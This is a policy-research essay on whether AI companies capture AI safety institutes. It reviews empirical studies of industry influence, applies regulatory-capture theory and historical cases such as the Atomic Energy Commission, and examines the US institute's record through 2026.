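Researchers who study industry influence on AI policy have interviewed experts, coded news stories, analysed Senate testimony and counted the sources that companies and others cite to regulators. They have not had large sets of comparable official decisions to study. Their methods reveal a lot about how companies try to influence policy, but little about whether they succeed.

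### Which channels do companies use?

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, most of them American. They showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13. Ten interviews covered academic capture, in which companies influence policy through researchers who depend on their money or computers, and nine covered information management. Only four experts considered donations and gifts important.

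Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to hold back competitors. One economist thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered to newcomers when training a model could cost billions of dollars.

Most of the experts interviewed did not believe that industry had captured US policy at that point, though many worried about how much influence it had. They had few outcomes to judge, because no government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI.

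None of the experts thought companies were trying to influence how governments structured their regulatory bodies, or that officials had come to identify with the AI industry as Kwak says bank regulators did with bankers. But when they answered, the British AI safety institute was only months old, and the US institute had not yet signed its first testing agreements.

Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random and left out anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose models. Their counts therefore show which channels a small group of informed outsiders considered important, not how often companies used them.

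In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms that can enable capture, in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, influence over markets, evasion of the law, and influence over public debate and knowledge. They coded 100 news articles for these mechanisms and found 249 instances. The most common categories were influence over debate and knowledge, which appeared in 55 articles, and evasion of the law, such as ignoring privacy or copyright rules. The most common arguments for weaker regulation reported in the articles were that rules stifle innovation (16 articles) and create red tape (15).

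Many of these instances would not count as capture under Wei and colleagues' two-part test. For example, a company that breaks a privacy law may harm the public without influencing any policymaker.

The results also depended heavily on where the articles came from. Birhane and colleagues drew 25 of them from a collection that experts had compiled of stories about regulation and industry's influence on debate. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set (about ten articles) and 3% of the second (about two). Lobbying could still have been common during the period Reuters covered, because a private meeting makes the news only if a reporter hears about it, whereas copyright lawsuits are public.

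The coding required a lot of judgement too. Two people read each of the 100 articles separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, which made the final labels consistent, but another team might choose different ones.

Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture exists, and that their data cannot link any mechanism to a regulatory outcome. They still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. That may be good advice, but it would need other evidence to support it.

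### Do companies set the terms of the debate?

Experts mentioned agenda-setting more than any other channel, and congressional hearings are one of the few places where outsiders can watch for it. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings included 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. She grouped the statements by theme and identified three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators shared: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies are advancing the nation's values and interests by building it.

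Her best evidence of influence is that senators sometimes repeated industry's claims without the caveats. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the first hearing that AI might one day help cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, gave curing cancer as an example of AI's "enormously productive uses".

In other cases it is unclear who influenced whom. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the third hearing that the AI "genie is already out of the bottle", but Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first. Blumenthal doubted that a pause in AI development would ever happen, which suited the industry. But two of the witnesses at that hearing, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a public letter calling for a pause, so he had probably considered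 the idea and found it unrealistic.

Leach also overstates industry's share of the witnesses. She writes that industry representatives were ten of sixteen participants, but her appendix lists all 21 witnesses and classes only eight purely as current members of the technology industry. Former OpenAI and Google employees testified at the last hearing.

Leach chose representative quotations and did not count how often each idea appeared. A stronger test would compare how often each senator expressed an idea before and after hearing it from a company, though it would not measure how senators voted. The ideas still matter for AI safety institutes, because a legislator who believes that nobody can slow AI down has little reason to let an institute delay a release.

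### Do companies supply most of the evidence?

Companies could also gain influence by giving regulators more technical evidence than anyone else can. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for this in public comments on AI. They found 40 cases in which US federal agencies asked for comments and later issued a response, such as a report or guidance. They collected 13,698 comments and removed duplicates and anything shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

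Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Universities cited 2.4 times as many in comments of the same length, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did. Tran and colleagues suggest that the two divide the work: companies rely on informal sources, and their associations make the legal case. A researcher who counted only the companies' comments would therefore underestimate the evidence that industry supplies.

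Tran and colleagues also checked how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. Just 38 of 779 commenters made 55% of these self-citations. Of those 38, 13 were civil society groups, ten were businesses and nine were universities, so the practice was not limited to industry. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities. Tran and colleagues treat this difference as a lead for further study because it rests on only 117 business citations.

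They find little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry control what regulators know. This is a fair reading of the citations, but citations may be a poor measure of a developer's advantage. A developer's most valuable knowledge is about its own models, and much of it is unpublished. If OpenAI told an agency that a proposed test would not work on its next model, officials might give that unsourced claim more weight than ten academic references.

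Tran and colleagues could not measure what effect the comments had, partly because many of the requests have not led to a regulation. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may mention a comment mainly to show a court that they read it. Businesses could also have more influence while citing less evidence, as Yackee and Yackee's earlier finding about business comments suggests.

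### What could researchers count at an institute?

None of these four studies observed an evaluator deciding how long to test a model or how to word a finding. Six indicators would measure an institute's work more directly, but the public can see only parts of them today.

| Indicator | What is public today | What researchers still need |
|---|---|---|
| Share of evaluations published | The reports that institutes release | The number of evaluations they carried out |
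| Delay before publication | Publication dates | The date each test ended and the date the developer saw a draft |
| Releases changed after a finding | Cases that an institute or developer chooses to reveal | A list of findings and the developer's response to each |
| Access refused | Cases that someone chooses to reveal | A log of requests, replies and who made each decision |
| Staff origins and destinations | Leaders' careers, and those of staff who post them online | A full list of people who joined or left |
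| Share of budget from industry | Budget totals | The value of free access, computing and engineers' time |

Researchers can make useful counts from public records when institutes publish enough detail. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies the role of every member institute in three joint testing exercises by an international network of AI safety institutes. In one exercise, Kenyan researchers built tests about fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili. Such counts can show which institutes design tests and which mainly translate them, but not whether any institute was lenient with a developer.

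The share of evaluations that an institute publishes is most useful when researchers can calculate it separately for good and bad results. Suppose an institute completes 20 evaluations, ten flattering to the developer and ten embarrassing, and publishes nine of the flattering ones and three of the embarrassing ones. The overall share of 60% sounds reasonable, but it hides the difference between 90% for flattering results and 30% for embarrassing ones.

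The number of evaluations the US institute has left unpublished is not known. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, the institute kept testing models internally after it stopped publishing assessments in June 2026. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it was still not publishing its research. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the British institute's evaluation reports and other publications as providing more transparency than any other voluntary regime.

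Researchers would also need to know whether an institute was free to publish. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that companies usually control the terms of outside evaluations, which can restrict what evaluators report. A low share might reflect a contract the institute signed beforehand rather than a decision it made after seeing the results.

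The average publication delay can look short because it leaves out reports that never appear. If an institute publishes five reports after 20 days each and permanently shelves another five, the average is still 20 days. Researchers should count the shelved reports as still waiting. They should also record whether each report came out before the model did, since a warning is less useful to a hospital that has already installed the model.

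**Changed releases.** A developer that fixes a flaw after an institute reports it may have been planning to fix it anyway. The institute's influence would be clearest when the developer had not known about the flaw or had decided not to fix it. A high rate of fixes can also be misleading. If evaluators report only the flaws a developer is willing to fix, every finding will lead to a change and the institute will look very influential.

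According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, no one has to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses to let the British institute test a model before release. The public learned about Mythos 5.1 because the institute's director told a committee chair. A log of refusals should name who made the decision, because a government can tell a developer to withhold a model.

If developers have never refused an institute's requests, the institute may have good relations with them, or it may ask only for what it expects to get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that assessors may avoid findings that could lose them access to future models. Researchers could test whether this worry is justified by comparing how often developers refuse requests after mild and harsh reports. For example, if developers refused 2 of 40 requests (5%) after mild reports but 6 of 20 (30%) after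 harsh ones, that would suggest they punish criticism, provided the requests were otherwise similar.

The backgrounds of institute directors are easy to find. Hindustan Times reports that the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign in April 2026, only days after he began leading the US institute. Researchers could trace many junior evaluators through online career histories, as Lucca and colleagues did for bank regulators. Linking evaluators to their decisions would be harder because institutes may have good security reasons not to name them.

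Budget figures can understate how much AI safety institutes depend on industry because they can leave out free help. Governments fund both the US and British institutes, so on budgets alone both would look almost entirely independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* notes that developers offer credits for using their models in safety research. If an institute had a budget of $10 million and also received $5 million worth of model access and computing from developers, industry would supply a third of its resources without appearing in its accounts.

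Public information about AI safety institutes may later be removed. The Commerce Department announced the US institute's agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft on 5 May 2026, but the announcement had disappeared from its website by 11 May, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. Saving dated copies would let researchers count agreements even after the announcements are taken down.

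Freedom-of-information requests are a slow substitute for routine publication. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the Trump administration's voluntary AI testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September 2026. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

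The risk of helping attackers is a poor reason to withhold most of these indicators. An institute could publish how many evaluations it completed, how many requests developers refused and how long its reports took without revealing how to misuse a model.

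## Can a new agency without an established clientele be captured?

A new AI safety institute has no established clientele, and even the oldest institutes have dealt with developers only since 2023. This is reassuring if capture develops slowly, as the public loses interest and officials get used to the firms they oversee, but much less so if an industry can shape an agency while legislators are still writing the law that creates it.

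### The case that capture takes time

The political scientist Marver Bernstein gave the classic account of slow capture in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), which describes a life cycle with four stages. In gestation, reformers campaign against some abuse, often for decades, until Congress passes a compromise law. In youth, the new commission is zealous but inexperienced, and its mandate is vague. By maturity, the reformers have moved on, and officials would rather keep a quiet relationship with the industry than fight the original abuse. In old age, the commission mostly protects the firms it once fought. By this account, the British and US institutes are still young and should be about as independent as they will ever be.

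An agency might avoid this decline by finding supporters outside the industry. Sabatier (1975), in *Social movements and regulatory agencies*, started from Bernstein's suggestion that decay begins when the groups that support regulation disappear. He used case studies to examine when an agency tries to build up such groups and when they can keep watching it after public concern fades. An AI safety institute might look for supporters among hospitals, banks and water companies, which must defend their computers against attackers who use AI. If they relied on the institute's reports every month, they would notice when the reports became vague and could complain to legislators.

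Economists have a different reason to expect capture to take time. *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort, 1999) models capture as the result of repeated dealings between an agency and an interest group. Courts will not enforce an exchange of favours between an official and a company, so each needs some other reason to trust the other.

An example with invented numbers shows where that trust could come from. Suppose an evaluator can soften one report a year, which gains a developer 10 points, and the developer afterwards returns a favour that uses up 6 of them. If the developer kept the 6 points instead, she would never help it again, and it would lose a net gain of 4 points in every later year. If the chance that they will still be dealing with each other a year later is always *p*, the expected total of those later gains is 4*p*/(1 − *p*). The developer does better by returning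 the favour only if this total is more than 6, which requires *p* to be above 0.6. At *p* = 0.8 the total is 16, so the developer returns the favour. At *p* = 0.5 it is only 4, so the developer would keep the points, and the evaluator, expecting this, refuses to help. An impatient developer cares less about later years, which has the same effect as a lower *p*.

De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, reach a similar result for the revolving door. A firm cannot credibly promise an official a later job if the firm is impatient or deals with the official only once.

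These models give less support than they seem to for the idea that capture is slow. In the example, the expected length of the future relationship between the evaluator and the developer matters, not how long they have already dealt with each other. An evaluator who expects to test one company's models for the next decade could have a reason to trust it from the first test. But she starts without evidence of the company's patience, and in Martimort's model the outcome depends on what each side knows as well as on how patient it is. An institute that politicians might close next year is poorly suited to this kind of deal.

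### Do agencies decay as they age?

*Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity* (Meier and Plumlee, 1978), the main test of the life cycle theory, followed eight American regulatory agencies over their whole lives and did not find the predicted decay. As the agencies aged, they did not necessarily lose political support, and they did not become more rigid or more captured.

This is evidence against Bernstein's theory. But if capture does not increase with age, being new gives an agency no special protection. The agencies may have been free of capture throughout, or captured from the start. Eight agencies are also too few to rule out decay in some kinds of agency.

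*A Cycle of Organizational Strategy* (Withane, 1988) found a cycle in data on eight American regulatory agencies, which moved from defensive strategies to analytical ones and then to strategies for growth, the opposite direction from decline. This doesn't settle whether they were captured, since an agency can grow by pleasing the industry it regulates.

Bernstein himself had become cautious by 1961. He wrote in *The Regulatory Process* that the generalisation about captured regulators had gained credence "partly by repetition", and that scholars had published few thorough studies of how industries affected the agencies that regulated them.

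Bernstein's life cycle theory also cannot easily explain agencies that recover, because it has no stage in which an old commission becomes vigorous again. Weingast (1978) pointed out in *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture* that the Federal Trade Commission had returned to consumer protection after years of sheltering small businesses from competition. The Federal Communications Commission began to encourage competition with the Bell telephone system in 1965.

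Weingast proposed "political cycles" instead. In his model, legislators reward whichever groups affect their chances of re-election, so a mass movement can win an agency that works for the public. If voters stop caring, legislators have only the industry left to please and policy shifts towards it, but it shifts back if voters start caring again.

He tested this by looking at budgets in five areas of regulation. He reasoned that helping a scattered public costs an agency more than helping an organised industry, so a Congress that wants to protect the public has to give the agency more money. The political cycles model fitted best in four areas, though he called the results preliminary. The exception was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). After a public controversy, Congress strengthened drug regulation in 1962, and the share of the FDA's work devoted to medical evaluation rose from 5%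 to 19% by 1968. Yet the studies he relied on found that neither consumers nor drug companies had benefited. Budgets are evidence of Congress's aims, which it may not have achieved.

### The case that capture can come first

George Stigler argued in a 1971 article that an industry usually acquires regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He rejected the idea that industries slowly corrupt agencies founded to serve the public. If he was right, a new agency may be captured from the start.

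Stigler showed that the Interstate Commerce Commission, founded in 1887, protected railroads from truckers in the 1920s and 1930s. Weingast pointed out that this fits both an agency that served railroads from the start and one that began to serve them after 30 years. Only evidence from the commission's early years could show which happened.

The evidence on whether new agencies are captured is mixed. Robert Spann and Edward Erickson found that in the Interstate Commerce Commission's first years, prices fell for short journeys but rose for long ones, with a loss overall. They concluded that the commission existed to help the railroads. Weingast replied that farmers, not consumers in general, had campaigned for the law, and that the cheaper short journeys may have been what the farmers wanted. He found a similar weakness in the case against the Civil Aeronautics Board, since fares on the routes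 it regulated were hardly higher than on unregulated routes in the late 1940s, and the large difference appeared about a decade later.

In 1989, Terry Moe gave a different explanation for why a new agency may be weak from the start. Passing a law in the United States requires agreement from many people, so the losing side can often demand concessions. Opponents who cannot stop a new agency can ask for a structure that will make it fail, such as slow procedures, divided authority or easy appeals. Supporters also add restrictions, because they fear what the agency might do under a hostile president. Moe's examples included the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which sets and enforces workplace safety rules. Under the 1970 law that created it, a separate commission hears employers' appeals and an institute in another department does the research.

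Opponents of compulsory AI testing might, for example, win concessions that require the institute to give a developer 30 days' notice of a finding, allow 30 days for a reply and then wait up to 60 days for an appeal panel. Each step sounds fair, but together they take up to 120 days. If the developer releases a new model every three months, the public may hear about a flaw only after the next model is on sale, even if the institute's staff are completely honest.

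Stigler and Moe therefore expect different kinds of early capture. An industry seeking protection from competitors would want an agency strong enough to keep them out, whereas one that wants to be left alone would want a weak agency. Moe's mechanism does not always involve capture, because a legislator who distrusts officials may demand an appeal panel without prompting from a company.

### Where AI testing belongs in Wilson's table

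The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. People organise more readily when they have a lot at stake, so each combination produces a different kind of politics.

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics, as when publishers and AI developers fight over copyright | Client politics, as when taxpayers fund tests that help a few developers |
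| **Benefits spread over many** | Entrepreneurial politics, as when the law makes developers pay to fix dangerous models | Majoritarian politics, as when taxpayers fund cyber defences for everyone |

Capture is easiest in client politics, because the beneficiaries are organised and almost nobody else has a reason to object. In entrepreneurial politics, someone has to rally a scattered public against an organised industry, as Ralph Nader did over unsafe cars in the 1960s. Once public attention fades, the agency may have to deal with the industry without public support.

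Voluntary AI testing is a case of client politics, in which a few organizations benefit and the public shares the cost. The US institute's budget of about $10 million costs each American household less than eight cents a year. The same budget comes to $2 million for each of the five developers that have testing agreements with the institute. These developers get technical advice and can say that the government has tested their models.

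This placement may seem unfair, since everyone gains if the tests prevent a disaster. But Wilson's categories depend on which costs and benefits people notice, and few voters will ever know that a test prevented something. Developers bear costs too, including staff time and the risk of embarrassment. They can leave when those costs become too high, though, so the ones who stay presumably expect to gain on balance. (That inference is weaker if a company stays mainly because it fears annoying the government.)

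Compulsory testing is a case of entrepreneurial politics, because a developer could no longer withdraw from testing and might have to delay a profitable release. Developers who support a voluntary institute may therefore oppose a law that gives it powers, or try to shape the law in the way Moe described. If banks and hospitals organised to demand better tests, the situation would move towards interest-group politics, and developers would face opponents with a lot at stake.

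### The Atomic Energy Commission and the industry it created

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had almost no private industry to regulate when Congress created it in 1946. The government owned the reactors and the nuclear fuel. The same law created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, to handle atomic legislation for both chambers. The AEC, the Joint Committee and the industry that came later formed what scholars have described as the atomic energy subgovernment.

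The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) helped to create its own clientele in little more than a decade. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the AEC to develop an economically viable and safe industry. The AEC subsidised reactors until private demand took off. According to Weingast's figures, American utilities ordered seven nuclear plants in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 30 in 1967.

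It also had trouble keeping regulation apart from promotion. Bernstein observed in 1961 that nobody could easily separate the two while reactor technology was changing fast and safety requirements were uncertain. Until reactors could make a profit, officials also had to consider how safety rules would affect companies' finances. Bernstein was not very alarmed by this, because "no firm wants to construct an unsafe nuclear reactor" or sell an unsafe vaccine. But a firm can still do so unintentionally, as Cutter Laboratories surely did in 1955 when it sold polio vaccine that contained live virus and paralysed some of the children who received it.

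Until the late 1960s no organised group opposed the nuclear industry, and Weingast judged that policy in those years served only the industry. Then environmental groups began to contest licences. In the Calvert Cliffs case of 1971, a court ruled that a new environmental law required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to study the environmental effects of each new plant. Congress could have exempted the AEC, as it had exempted railroads from competition law in 1948, but it let the ruling stand.

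Weingast took this as evidence that Congress no longer sided only with the industry. The budgets are harder to interpret. Between 1972 and 1976, licensing spending per pending case rose about 16% a year, roughly twice the rate of inflation. The increase helped companies that wanted quick decisions, but it was not enough to clear the backlog. Weingast could not compare it with growth in the years before environmental groups became active, because the budgets of the mid-1960s did not list regulation separately.

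The environmental groups were also not the main cause of delay. Between companies that applied in 1966 and those that applied in 1970, the average wait for a construction permit roughly tripled whether or not anyone contested it, from 8.7 months to 28.3 for uncontested permits and from 13.8 to 40.8 for contested ones. This points to an overloaded commission. New orders fell from 36 in 1973 to one in 1976 as nuclear plants became more expensive than coal.

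In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to a separate agency. Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy three years later.

The AEC's early years fail both tests for capture, because the nuclear industry barely existed and could not have influenced policy in its favour. The commission promoted nuclear power because Congress had ordered it to. But the order gave officials a stake in the industry's success, and once the companies had grown, they could benefit from that stake without having to win anyone over. AI safety institutes were also new, but several of the developers they hoped to test were already rich and well connected.

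### The Federal Radio Commission, captured at birth?

Critics have long said the Federal Radio Commission was captured from its first year. Their main evidence is its refusal in 1927 to widen the broadcast band, although every major interest group opposed widening it. Moss and Lackow (2008), in *Rethinking the Role of History in Law & Economics*, found that broadcasters at the commission's hearings disagreed among themselves. Radio manufacturers feared that stations would move to wavelengths their sets could not receive, according to ProMarket, which draws on Moss and Decker's *Capturing History* (2014).

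The commission was nevertheless poorly placed to resist anyone. Congress had hurriedly created it to stop stations from interfering with each other's signals. According to *The Davis Amendment and The Federal Radio Act of 1927*, it began with no resources of its own, the Senate had not confirmed all its members, and two of them were gone within a year. Its statute required it to license stations in the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", a phrase that could justify almost any choice between two applicants.

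Its later allocation of wavelengths is better evidence of industry influence. The commission reserved the best frequencies, called clear channels, for single high-powered stations, and 21 of the 24 stations that received one were owned by or affiliated with a network. Bunk, a history website, reports that soon after its creation the commission held unpublicised meetings with executives and engineers from NBC and CBS. NBC was founded in 1926 and CBS in 1927, so the networks were as new as the commission.

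Even this isn't proof, because the meetings show that the networks had access, not that they changed any decisions. Stations with more money could afford better transmitters, so an honest engineer who wanted clear reception might have chosen many of the same stations. To distinguish network influence from technical merit, a researcher would have to check whether well-equipped independent stations did worse than network stations of the same quality.

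Others think the mistake was creating a commission at all. According to the Hoover Institution's account of his book, the economist Thomas Hazlett argues that the Commerce Department had already worked out how to recognise stations' property rights in the airwaves. If so, the chaos that supposedly made the commission necessary could have been resolved without one. Some of the historians and economists in Broadband Breakfast's *From the Beginning, Politics Triggered Broadcasting* thought that regulation under the public interest standard had repeatedly protected established companies. That claim covers five decades of regulation, though, and doesn't show who shaped the decisions of 1927.

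An agency that favors an industry early on can later change course. In 1941 the commission's successor, the Federal Communications Commission, adopted rules against the networks' control of stations, which led NBC to sell one of its two networks.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 to resist the influence that critics blamed for weak bank regulation before the financial crisis. Its main job was to protect consumers rather than keep banks healthy. Its funding came from the Federal Reserve, so bankers could not threaten its budget through a friendly appropriations committee. A single director led it for a five-year term, and the president could dismiss the director only for misconduct or neglect. It also collected complaints from the public, which gave it information that banks did not control.

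Opponents still won concessions of the kind Moe described. Congress exempted most car dealers from the bureau's authority and let a council of other financial regulators veto rules that endangered the financial system. In 2011, 44 Republican senators said they would not confirm any director until Congress replaced the single director with a board and took control of the bureau's budget. The Senate did not confirm a director until 2013.

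Politicians and the Supreme Court later removed much of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's protection. In 2018 the acting director, Mick Mulvaney, asked the Federal Reserve for no money for one quarter. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the president could dismiss the director at will. In February 2025 another acting director, Russell Vought, told the staff to stop nearly all their work. That July, Congress cut the limit on the bureau's funding from 12% to 6.5% of a sum based on the Federal Reserve's expenses.

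Financial companies had lobbied against the bureau from the beginning and may have contributed to these decisions. But Republican politicians had openly opposed it for more than a decade, and voters had elected them. Without evidence that pressure from companies caused the cuts, political control is the simpler explanation.

The bureau's design seems to have protected it better from the industry than from elected politicians. Estache and Martimort observe in *Politics, transaction costs, and the design of regulatory institutions* that a government has only a limited ability to commit itself. A Congress that gives an agency secure funding cannot stop a later Congress from taking the money away.

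### When is a young agency exposed?

The theories and cases suggest five conditions that leave a new agency open to capture. The table applies them to the three agencies around the time each began to regulate.

| Condition | Atomic Energy Commission | Federal Radio Commission | Consumer bureau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | Yes | No, there were over 700 stations, but two networks were growing | No |
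| One source of information | Yes, mainly the commission and its contractors | Partly | No, it had complaints as well as bank records |
| Duty to promote the industry | Yes | Not explicitly | No |
| No rival constituency | Yes, until the late 1960s | Partly | No, consumer groups supported it |
| Unsettled statute | Yes | Yes | Partly |

A few firms can organise more easily than many. If a weak rule saves six companies $10 million each, each has good reason to pay a lobbyist. If it saves 6,000 companies $10,000 each, the total is the same $60 million, but most would rather let somebody else pay. Yet a small industry is also easier to supervise. Bernstein thought that the National Institutes of Health regulated vaccines more effectively than the FDA regulated drugs, partly because it dealt closely with a few manufacturers instead of thousands of distributors. The danger of having few firms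 is therefore greatest when the agency also needs their goodwill.

Relying on a single source of information is dangerous even when that source is the agency. In the early nuclear industry, government laboratories and their contractors held much of the expertise, so the companies had no great advantage over the Atomic Energy Commission. But outsiders who doubted a reactor's safety lacked independent experts. In AI, the developers hold the private information, so both the institute and its critics may have to rely on what the developers tell them.

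When an agency must promote an industry as well as oversee it, bad news about the industry counts as a failure at half of the agency's job. For example, officials might have to report each year how many serious flaws they found and how many American models foreign customers bought. Publishing a flaw would improve the first figure but might reduce the second, and officials would understand this without any company telling them.

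If the law leaves an agency's purpose unsettled, officials have little to cite when a company objects to a decision, and critics have no clear standard for judging the result. Bernstein suggested that regulation works better once people agree on what the goals in its statute mean, though he offered this as a hypothesis for others to test. An AI safety institute with no statute is in an even weaker position.

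Three agencies are too few to establish which condition matters most, especially since the AEC met all five. But the AEC's later history suggests that rival constituencies matter. Around 1971 it still dealt with a handful of reactor makers and had to promote nuclear power, but it could no longer attend only to the industry's wishes because environmental groups had appeared and Congress had passed a law they could enforce in court. Either change alone might have achieved much less.

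## Does the record of the US institute fit capture?

The US institute meets most of the conditions that make a young agency vulnerable to capture. It deals with a handful of developers, depends on them for information, has no statute and is supposed to help the industry whose models it tests. Yet most of the pressure that outsiders can trace came from the White House, and the best-known developer opposed some of it. National security secrecy may explain part of the institute's silence, and its lack of legal authority explains why officials could ignore its findings. The most plausible case of industry capture is the White House's decision to rule out compulsory approval of new models, which was made above the institute.

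Reporters got much of this story from people they did not name, so some parts of the record are firmer than others.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic sign testing agreements | Official announcement |
| June 2025 | The Commerce Department renames the institute and gives it a new mission | Official announcement |
| April 2026 | The White House removes the director, Collin Burns | Press reports, with unnamed officials on the motive |
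| May 2026 | The department announces agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, then the announcement disappears | Official announcement, with unnamed sources on who ordered its removal |
| June 2026 | White House officials halt published assessments | Unnamed sources, though members of Congress later complained openly |
| July 2026 | Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigns | Press reports, without a confirmed reason |
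| August 2026 | The White House finishes a testing framework but does not publish it | Press reports |
| October–November 2026 | Institute officials start to answer to the White House | Unnamed sources |

### Voluntary agreements and a new mission

No law let the institute demand a model in 2024, which is enough to explain why testing was voluntary and why OpenAI and Anthropic could set conditions on access. To show capture, a critic would need evidence that the companies had helped keep compulsory testing out of the law. Even with voluntary access, the institute and its British counterpart published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024.

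In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce kept the institute inside NIST but told it to serve as industry's main contact in government and to defend American technology against foreign regulation. The new mission covered every developer and followed a change of president, as one would expect under political control. Developers presumably liked the new mission, but that doesn't show that they caused it. The department's drafts and its correspondence with developers in the preceding months could help show who did, but that evidence is missing.

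The mission gave officials a reason to go easy on developers even if no developer had asked them to. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the institute, starting with the "diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the U.S. economy". The others were encouraging the use of American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. Testing American models for dangerous abilities could come under secure deployment, but it was not a focus area of its own. The Atomic Energy Commission was in a similar position after Congress told it to build up nuclear power.

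NIST also broadened the scope of its AI consortium, as FedScoop reported. Even if all five developers with testing agreements joined, they would be a small minority of its roughly 280 members, although they know far more about the newest models than most members do. The consortium looks like ordinary consultation. A stronger claim would require its minutes and a comparison of what developers proposed with what NIST adopted.

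### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he began leading the institute. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times carried, some unnamed officials felt the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason. Their impression does not prove what the White House intended.

Removing a director because he used to work for Anthropic doesn't fit capture by Anthropic. The removal could serve Anthropic's rivals, who might not want a competitor's former employee to see their unreleased models. If a rival had asked for it and the institute's evaluations had got worse as a result, the case could meet Wei and colleagues' two-part test. Neither Hindustan Times nor Transformer reports such a request.

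The White House may also have wanted to avoid a conflict of interest, which would guard against capture. In that case it should have worried about ties to other developers too. But according to Transformer, Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models do what people intend, was still the institute's head of AI safety after Burns left. A director has more power than a head of safety, so officials could reasonably treat the two men differently. Still, the contrast suggests that they objected to Anthropic in particular. Messages between the White House and the Commerce Department could confirm this.

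Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) described his departure as a resignation. But Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the White House had reportedly "ousted" both Burns and Fall. Without a reliable account of why Fall left, his departure is not good evidence for any explanation.

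*Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the institute's acting head. The institute still had no permanent head in November. Raman also has to run the rest of NIST, and a temporary head is badly placed to resist the White House or an angry developer. The vacancy could therefore make capture easier even if no company caused it.

### The announcement that disappeared

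In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It had also "renegotiated" the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the administration's policies, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The announcement was gone within a week. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered the institute to take it down while they completed an executive order on AI. If these unnamed sources are right, White House control best explains the removal. Secrecy explains it poorly because the news was already public. So does capture, because the three companies lost an official statement that the government would be testing their models.

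The agreements would be better evidence than the announcement. Suppose the 2024 agreement with OpenAI let the institute publish its findings after showing the company a draft, but the 2026 version required the company's consent. An investigator could then find out whether OpenAI or the White House had asked for the change.

### Why did the White House rule out compulsory approval?

When the department announced the new agreements, Axios noted reports that the administration was considering "pre-clearance", which would require developers to get approval before releasing new models. President Trump signed the executive order on 2 June. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order directed agencies to design a voluntary framework and explicitly did not authorise compulsory licensing or pre-clearance. Under the framework, developers could give the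 government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

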